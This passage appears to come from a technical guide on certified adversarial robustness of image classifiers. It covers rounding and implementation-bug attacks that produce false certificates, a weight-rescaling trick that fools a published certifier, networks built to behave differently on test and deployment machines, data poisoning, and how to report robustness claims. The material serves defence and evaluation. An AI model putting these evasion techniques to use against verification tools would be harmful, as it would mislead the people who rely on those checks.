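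A normal test set does not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are uniform. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that an MNIST digit is an 8, and it remains so under changes of 0.4. A network can score well by relying on such clues, though they have little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

### Choosing ε

In this failure, the theorem and the program are both sound. Whoever chose ε wrongly assumed that no change within that limit would alter the image's true label.

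A smaller ε makes it safer to assume that changes within the radius preserve an image's true label, but it can't make that assumption safe for every image. Tramèr and colleagues give an ImageNet example in which an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size would still label the pineapple a goldfinch, and one certified only for smaller changes might misclassify an image after a larger change that people can't see. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure that always agrees with people is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a measure would let a program label any image correctly from its nearest labelled example.

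There is evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. The usual budget of 8/255 is well below this, but an attack within that budget still seems able to change the true label of about 7% of test images.

Before certifying a classifier, its builder can test the perturbation budget ε on people. This means altering a sample of images towards other classes within ε, having people label them, and publishing the share that changed class. Tramèr and colleagues used 4,000 labels in their study, half of them for unaltered digits. Someone should edit part of the sample by hand, because the study's automatic attack at ε = 0.4 changed people's labels less than half as often as hand editing did.

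Data augmentation is a partial remedy. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker had rotated and shifted, then altered with PGD. These networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it ran 40 PGD steps on each of ten rotated and shifted copies of every training image.

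### How rounding breaks a proof

The proofs behind certificates usually assume exact real numbers, but computers round numbers. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. It can store only even whole numbers between 16,777,216 and 33,554,432, so adding 0.9 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, while adding 1.2 gives 16,777,218.

A classifier with one input can show the effect on a certificate. It answers A if the following score is positive and B otherwise:

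s(x) = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 − 0.5

In exact arithmetic the large numbers cancel, so s(x) = x − 0.5. At x = 1.2 the score is 0.7 and the label is A. The score changes exactly as fast as x, so the certified radius is also 0.7. In float32, x = 1.2 gives a score of 1.5, and the label is still A. But x = 0.9 gives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the label is B. This input is 0.3 away from 1.2, well inside the certified radius, so the certificate is false for the float32 program.

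Real networks rarely contain such large cancelling numbers by accident, though an attacker can insert them. Rounding in the certifier's own calculation can also make it report a radius slightly larger than the true one.

### Attacks on the certifier's arithmetic

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked a complete verifier, a program that should decide exactly whether a network is robust at a given radius. They found inputs that disproved the verifier's results for an already trained network. They also designed networks for which an incomplete verifier, which uses conservative bounds, gave wrong results. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. This is a risk for anyone who downloads a network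 and relies on a verifier to check it.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked ordinary test images. They note that Jia and Rinard had first changed an image's brightness and then disproved the certificate of the changed image, which leaves the original image's certificate intact. Their own attack on a linear classifier has three steps:

1. Find the direction that leads to the decision boundary by the shortest route.
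2. Move the image in that direction by exactly the certified radius.
3. Try thousands of neighbouring floating-point values until one changes the label without exceeding the radius.

Computing the size of a change also involves rounding, so the study used two tests of success. The weak test uses the size as ordinary software computes it. The strong test uses an upper bound on the true size, so it accepts only real violations. On 45 linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, the attack succeeded on up to 23.24% of images under the weak test and up to 0.16% under the strong one. Most of the apparent violations therefore also depend on rounding in the measurement of the change.

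For neural networks, Jin and colleagues used only the weak test. They perturbed each image until the network's label changed, then ran a verifier to check whether the network was robust at that distance. A verifier based on mixed-integer programming wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on a normally trained network. The bound-propagation verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a much smaller network.

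These errors are usually tiny. In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius is 333.6087764918925 and the adversarial change measures 333.6087764918924. Such a change has no practical value to an attacker, because a slightly larger one would look the same and fall outside the certified radius.

Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius may not be enough, because the size of the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier with very large inputs and very small weights, and the error in its certified radius reached about 1,000.

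Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic as a remedy. The certifier stores a lower and an upper limit for every number, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For 1/3, it stores one floating-point number just below the true value and one just above. It then reports the lower limit of the computed radius. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to 0% under both tests. Interval arithmetic needs more computation, since multiplying two intervals can take four products instead of one. Jin and colleagues tried it only on linear classifiers.

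### Rounding in randomised smoothing

Larger gaps can occur under randomised smoothing. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, give a simple case with a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial example at a distance of 0.8. They use the same weakness to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10.

The smoothing theorem assumes that no base classifier can tell with certainty which of several nearby images a noisy copy came from. But when a computer adds noise to a pixel and rounds the result, the last digits can depend on the original pixel value. A base classifier that responds to those digits can then distinguish the images more reliably than the theorem assumes is possible.

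Voráček and Hein propose a remedy that gives sound certificates for quantised inputs, such as 8-bit images, at essentially the same speed as the usual unsound method, and needs only a source of fair coin flips. For the image classifiers they tested, the sound certificates were very similar to the unsound ones. Rounding therefore probably has little effect on the published smoothing results for honestly trained networks, but someone who certifies a network from an untrusted source should use the sound version.

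Jin and colleagues also report that their attack succeeded against smoothing on up to 21.11% of images, but rounding may explain little of that. Smoothing chose each label by a vote over only 100 noisy copies, and the attack tried 1,000 altered versions of each original image, so some labels could have changed by chance. With 10,000 copies, the rate fell to 4.79%. They acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to smoothing's built-in chance of error.

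### Bugs in a published certifier

Some false certificates come from ordinary programming mistakes. The Lipschitz certifier in which Tobler and colleagues found errors was published by Leino and colleagues, along with a method for training networks with small Lipschitz bounds. It adds an extra output to the network that means "not robust". If the top class is j, the extra output should have the score

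the maximum over all other classes i of (zᵢ + ε·L_ij)

When the extra output exceeds z_j, some other class could catch up with class j within ε, so the certifier withholds the certificate. The program should have excluded only class j from the maximum that gives this output, but it excluded every class whose score equalled the top score. If all the scores are equal, no class remains, so the extra output is minus infinity and the image gets a certificate at any ε.

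An image whose class scores are all zero lies on a border between classes, where the smallest change can alter the label, so its true certified radius is zero. An attacker who knows the network can use gradient descent to find such an image. Tobler and colleagues did this for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

A second bug made the Lipschitz bounds too small. The certifier estimates how much each layer can stretch a distance by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weights and rescaling it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 0.000000001 to the length before dividing. If the weights are very small, this addition shrinks the vector at every step, so the estimate comes out too low.

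Tobler and colleagues exploited this with an ordinary, undefended MNIST network. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last layer. With ReLU units, these changes cancel, so the network's outputs stay essentially the same. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images. Someone could publish such a network online, and buyers who checked it with a well-known tool could wrongly conclude that it was robust.

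Rounding caused a third error. For a network with weights near the smallest normal float32 value, about 10⁻³⁸, the program computed a Lipschitz bound of zero and certified everything.

### What a verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs about the code. The proof covers every step from the weights to the answer. If the program certifies the output for an input at ε, every other input within ε of it gets the same label. The program calculates with exact fractions, so rounding can't affect its own results.

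The replacement also uses a different method to measure how much a layer stretches distances. The repeated multiplication in the old program approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a bound even without a bug. Gram iteration approaches it from above. Starting from the weight matrix M₀, it computes

Mₙ₊₁ = MₙᵀMₙ, with the bound ‖Mₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the summed squared entries. For a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the true value is 1. The bound starts at 1.41 and falls to 1.19 after one round, 1.09 after two and 1.0002 after eleven. Stopping early therefore only makes the certified radii smaller than necessary.

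On the same networks, the verified program's certified accuracy was only 0.01 percentage points lower than the old program's for MNIST and 0.22 points lower for CIFAR-10. On a laptop, computing the bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, but this has to be done only once per network. Certifying each output then took about 8 milliseconds.

The program's greater limitation is that it handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. The CIFAR-10 network reached 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% certified accuracy at the same radius for the best network with an unverified certificate.

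The proof also relies on a few standard facts of linear algebra that the tools accept without proof. More importantly, it assumes exact arithmetic, while deployed networks use approximate arithmetic.

### Rounding in the deployed network

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this gap matters for the verified certifier. Lipschitz bounds are conservative, so they might leave enough margin to cover the network's rounding errors.

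Murray found false certificates for all three of Tobler and colleagues' networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the radii used in the original tests.

Murray then modified the MNIST network much as in the one-input example above, adding 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the resulting contribution in the output layer. This leaves the network almost unchanged in exact arithmetic but makes its float32 rounding errors about a million times larger. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another 8-bit image within the radius that the network labelled differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for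 CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's certificates, and the search could have missed others.

The same network can also give different results on different machines, because rounding depends on the order in which a processor adds numbers. A malicious designer could use these differences to make a network behave properly on the machine where it is tested but switch labels on another. A verifier that analyses only the exact-arithmetic network can't detect this, because the labels switch only when numbers are rounded.

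Murray's remedy adds two terms to the Lipschitz check. The certifier issues a certificate at ε only if, for every other class,

margin − L·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E_ball bounds it at any other image within ε. The bounds hold for any order of addition within a layer's weighted sums. With this check, the certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray found, and on the three modified networks it certified nothing at the original radii.

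These are the certified accuracies for the original networks. The last row uses tighter limits. To obtain them, the certifier also runs the network in float64, a format with about 16 decimal digits, and measures the actual difference.

| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.40% | 89.10% | 57.74% |
| Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
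| Certified, allowing for float32 rounding | 95.17% | 78.47% | 16.96% |
| The same, with float64 measurements | 95.31% | 79.08% | 27.52% |

Allowing for rounding error lowers certified accuracy slightly on the two easier datasets but by more than half on CIFAR-10. The drop is larger on CIFAR-10 because its images have many more input values, which makes their overall size larger relative to the certified radius, and the bounds on rounding error grow with the size of the input. Network size does not explain the difference, since a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost less than one percentage point.

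Murray computes the layer bounds in float64 while tracking the rounding error, which takes 19.5 seconds for CIFAR-10 instead of 19 hours. Checking each image then takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. But the method certifies nothing for networks that run in half precision (float16).

Murray's theorems have machine-checked proofs, but the Python program that applies them has no such proof. Murray used AI tools to develop both. This matters less for the proofs because a separate program checks every step, though a person still has to confirm that the theorems state the right thing. The Python code has been checked only by tests and a manual audit. The code reproduces the verified certifier's results in exact arithmetic, but the parts that handle rounding could still contain a bug like those in the earlier certifier.

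All these attacks on arithmetic work because the theorem assumes exact numbers, which the computer does not use. The equal-scores and rescaling bugs are implementation errors that better arithmetic alone would not have prevented.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also shrink a smoothed classifier's certified radii by altering some of its training images. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) studies this threat. Poisoning the training data is harder than attacking a finished network, because the attacker has to predict how each alteration will affect training.

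A small drop in the top label's share of the vote can greatly reduce the certified radius. If poisoning lowers that share from 90% to 80% in the earlier smoothing example, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.42, below the usual ℓ2 budget. The label on the unaltered image is still correct, so the damage may not appear in clean accuracy.

Poisoned training data can shrink a network's certificate even when the theorem and its assumptions hold and the program is correct. The smaller certificate is still valid, because the procedure measures the votes of the poisoned network itself. It would be a mistake to quote radii from someone else's training run, or to assume that a certified training method will give the usual protection regardless of the training data.

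Low-cost training can increase this risk. The robust self-training described earlier used 500,000 unlabelled images from a web collection, and few small projects could inspect that many by hand. Someone who copies a certified classifier or downloads a pretrained network also relies on training data they may never see.

The remedy is to certify the finished network on trusted images not used in training, and to report the results for each class in case the attacker targeted only one. A random sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images contains only about 50 per class, so the result for each class has a sampling error of up to 7 percentage points. With 500 images per class, the error falls to about 2 points, and certification would take about 21 hours at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported.

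This test can reveal weak certificates but can't repair them. The builder would still have to find the poisoned images or retrain on data from a trusted source, which may mean fewer images and lower robust accuracy.

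## Writing and judging a robustness claim

A robustness claim has to describe the network, the images and the threat model in enough detail for a reader to repeat the test or find its weak point.

### The parts of a claim

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The norm, the budget, what the attacker knows, and where the attacker can alter the image |
| Data | All training images, including unlabelled and generated ones, and the number and choice of test images |
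| Clean accuracy | The result for the same final network, with any test-time defence switched on |
| Attack | The name and version, steps, restarts and random draws, plus an adaptive attack if the defence needs one |
| Certifier | The method, radius and number format, the noise level, samples and α for smoothing, and the shares of images certified with a wrong label or left without an answer |
| Cost | Training, trial runs, generated images, pretrained models, and the computation to classify and certify one image |
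| Uncertainty | Sampling error and the spread between training runs |
| Known failures | Attacks that worked, classes that do badly, and kinds of change that nobody tested |

The "final network" should be the version that will be deployed. Quantised networks store their numbers in 8 bits or fewer to fit on phones and other small devices. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that these networks inherit the weaknesses of the original and that their lower precision amplifies errors. A result for the full-precision network may therefore not hold for the quantised version.

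A single total of GPU-hours can also be misleading. Cullen and colleagues ask researchers to report memory, time and how much of the work can run in parallel separately. Randomised smoothing needs many passes, but each GPU needs only enough memory to hold the network. Interval methods need few passes but more memory, which limits the size of the network.

### Sampling error

If 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images survive an attack, robust accuracy is 52%. The 95% margin of error is

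1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

or about 3 percentage points either way. Testing 10,000 images would reduce it to 1 point. The margin covers only the luck of the draw in choosing images, so testing more of them doesn't make up for a weak attack.

Testing two networks on the same images allows a finer comparison, because only the images on which they differ matter. Suppose a second network keeps its label on 540 of the 1,000. If 50 images keep their label only with the second network and 30 only with the first, the difference is 20 images with a margin of about 1.96 × √80, or 18, so the second network is probably better. If the counts are 150 and 130, the difference is still 20, but the margin rises to 33 and chance could explain the result. A paper that compares two networks should therefore report the result for each image as well as the totals.

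### A worked claim

The model and all the figures in this claim are invented:

> The classifier is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The claim covers a white-box attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255, but not ℓ2 changes, rotations, patches or poisoned training data. We trained the network on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500,000 images from a public diffusion model. We used the other 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and no test images, to choose the settings and the saved version of the network. The network labels 84.3% of the 10,000 unaltered test images correctly. On a random sample of 1,000 test images, it labels 840 correctly without an attack and 520 under standard AutoAttack, a robust accuracy of 52% (95% confidence interval 49% to 55%). Accuracy under attack was lowest for cats, at 28 of 101 images. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16/255, robust accuracy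 was 19%. Two further training runs gave 51% and 53% at 8/255 on the same sample. These robust accuracies are upper bounds, and the network provides no certified guarantees. Training took 10 hours on one GPU, after 40 hours of trial runs, and generating the images took 30 hours. The developers of the diffusion model report 1,000 GPU-hours for training it. Classifying an image takes one forward pass. The network, the attacked images and the result for each image are public.

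An overclaiming version of the same results might read:

> Our network guarantees 62% robustness to adversarial attacks, 2 points more than the previous best small model. It trains in 10 hours on one GPU and is ready for use in security cameras.

| Words | Fault |
|---|---|
| "guarantees" | AutoAttack gives an upper bound. Only a certificate could support a guarantee, and this network has none. |
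| "62%" | This is 520 divided by 840. It leaves out the 160 images that the network mislabels without any attack. |
| "adversarial attacks" | The test covered only ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. |
| "2 points more" | If the earlier model's 60% was a share of all test images, the new network is 8 points worse. |
| "10 hours" | The builder spent 80 hours, and the diffusion model took another 1,000. |
| "ready for use in security cameras" | The test used small photographs in ten classes, and people in front of a camera can change much more than 8/255. |

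The error in the 62% figure is the easiest to miss, because many papers report an attack's success rate among images the classifier labelled correctly. That rate is a valid measure of the attack, but subtracting it from 100% doesn't give robust accuracy.

The camera claim would be a fault even if every number were right, because a builder can learn very little about masks or cropped pictures from a 52% result at 8/255. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who didn't need gradients. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. In another case, researchers searched 4,600 inputs that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had mostly used simple methods such as cropping,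 masking and blurring. The search covered only inputs the detector was unsure about, so the researchers couldn't see what the most successful attackers did.

### The chance that a certified answer is right

Certified accuracy is the share of all test images, normally clean ones, that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies. It is easy to confuse with the chance that a certified answer is correct, which depends only on certified answers, including any given on attacked images.

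Suppose, purely for illustration, that a system certifies the right label for 60% of clean inputs and a wrong label for 5%. Of the attacked inputs, 80% get a spoofed certificate with a wrong label, and the rest get no certificate. Vo and colleagues reached similar success rates against some smoothed classifiers. Out of 10,000 inputs, the system then issues these certificates:

| Share of attacks | Clean, right | Clean, wrong | Spoofed | Chance that a certified answer is right |
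|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 | 500 | 0 | 92% |
| 1% | 5,940 | 495 | 80 | 91% |
| 10% | 5,400 | 450 | 800 | 81% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 4,000 | 41% |

With a share a of attacks, the last column is

0.60·(1 − a) / (0.65·(1 − a) + 0.80·a)

Certified accuracy on the clean test set is 60% in every row. When the attack share is above about 41%, a certified answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The builder can't measure this share in advance, and an attacker who can submit images freely can raise it.

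Even the first row depends on the share of clean images certified with a wrong label, which certified accuracy leaves out. Here that share is 5%. If it were 20%, the chance of a right answer without attacks would be 75% instead of 92%, with the same certified accuracy.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the only reliable information a certificate scheme currently gives an operator is the absence of a certificate. This is reasonable if it means that an uncertified label may be unstable and is worth checking. But a missing certificate should not be treated as a sign of an attack. In the example, 35% of clean inputs lack a certificate but only 20% of attacked ones do, so an uncertified input is less likely than the average input to be an attack.

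### Using certificates as one layer

Cullen and colleagues recommend that only people with trusted access to the model should see its certificates. A builder can follow this advice and still publish a claim that others can check, by reporting certified accuracy on a public test set and showing the certified radius for each incoming image only to the staff who run the system. Publishing the network, as the worked claim does, would let anyone compute those radii, so a builder has to choose between secrecy and full checking by outsiders. One compromise is to give auditors access under an agreement.

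Cullen and colleagues also want certificates to be one part of continuous risk management, alongside rules, automatic screening and human operators. The illustrative figures support this. Suppose that half of the 10,000 inputs are attacks and that an earlier check stops 90% of the attacks without rejecting any clean images. That leaves 5,000 clean images and 500 attacks. The system then issues 3,000 right certificates and 650 wrong ones, which raises the chance that a certified answer is right from 41% to 82%.

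This gain depends on whether the earlier check withstands attackers who know about it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them robustly, so a second neural network may be a poor choice for this layer. Verifying the identity of whoever submits an image, limiting the number of submissions, or asking for a second photograph can work without recognising an attack from its pixels. Submission limits must be strict, because recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier.

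An operator also needs context to interpret a radius. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 might include every other image in one dataset and none in another. Reporting the typical distance between test images of different classes, in the same norm, can provide some of that context.

Anyone who reports robustness in only one norm should convert the radius before implying protection in another. Cullen and colleagues prove that an ℓ∞ certificate protects against ℓ2 changes only up to the same radius. A certificate at 8/255 therefore covers ℓ2 changes of up to about 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

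Their remaining recommendations are for researchers. They want tests on more varied data than MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because results on these may not carry over. They suggest Instance Space Analysis, which measures how much of the range of possible inputs a dataset covers. They also want open certification code that outsiders can audit, and point to OpenDP, a privacy project that checks its code and proofs. VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, already compares success rates and running times under prescribed conditions, but it leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. A small project can't do much about these gaps, but it can publish its code and test on images from its own application.

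### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

NIST's guide is voluntary and sets no legal standard. In it, Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as defences that have proven resilient to evasion attacks, the guide's term for attacks that use adversarial examples. They warn that all three lower accuracy or add computation, and they leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

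Their advice on evaluation is stricter. Designers should try to break their own defences with strong adaptive attacks, and should measure accuracy and robustness together. A network with 84% clean accuracy and 52% robust accuracy is neither better nor worse overall than one with 87% and 50%, so the choice depends on the use. Nobody has a reason to prefer a third network with 83% and 48% if it requires the same resources. The guide also advises organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond adversarial testing.

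Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends on a system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples. The article does not specify a perturbation norm or budget, or a minimum robust accuracy.

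The EU AI Act also uses "robustness" differently from most of the research described here. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial changes from natural ones, such as a shift in the kind of data a system receives. In Article 15, the paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while adversarial examples come under cybersecurity. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the text doesn't expressly require them to include accuracy under attack. A provider could plausibly read this as permission to publish only clean accuracy, which doesn't measure how the system performs on adversarial examples.

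The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, gives biometrics, employment, education and migration as examples.
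- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the amendments partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance. Until those standards define an appropriate level of protection, a provider has to justify its own choice of threat model and tests.
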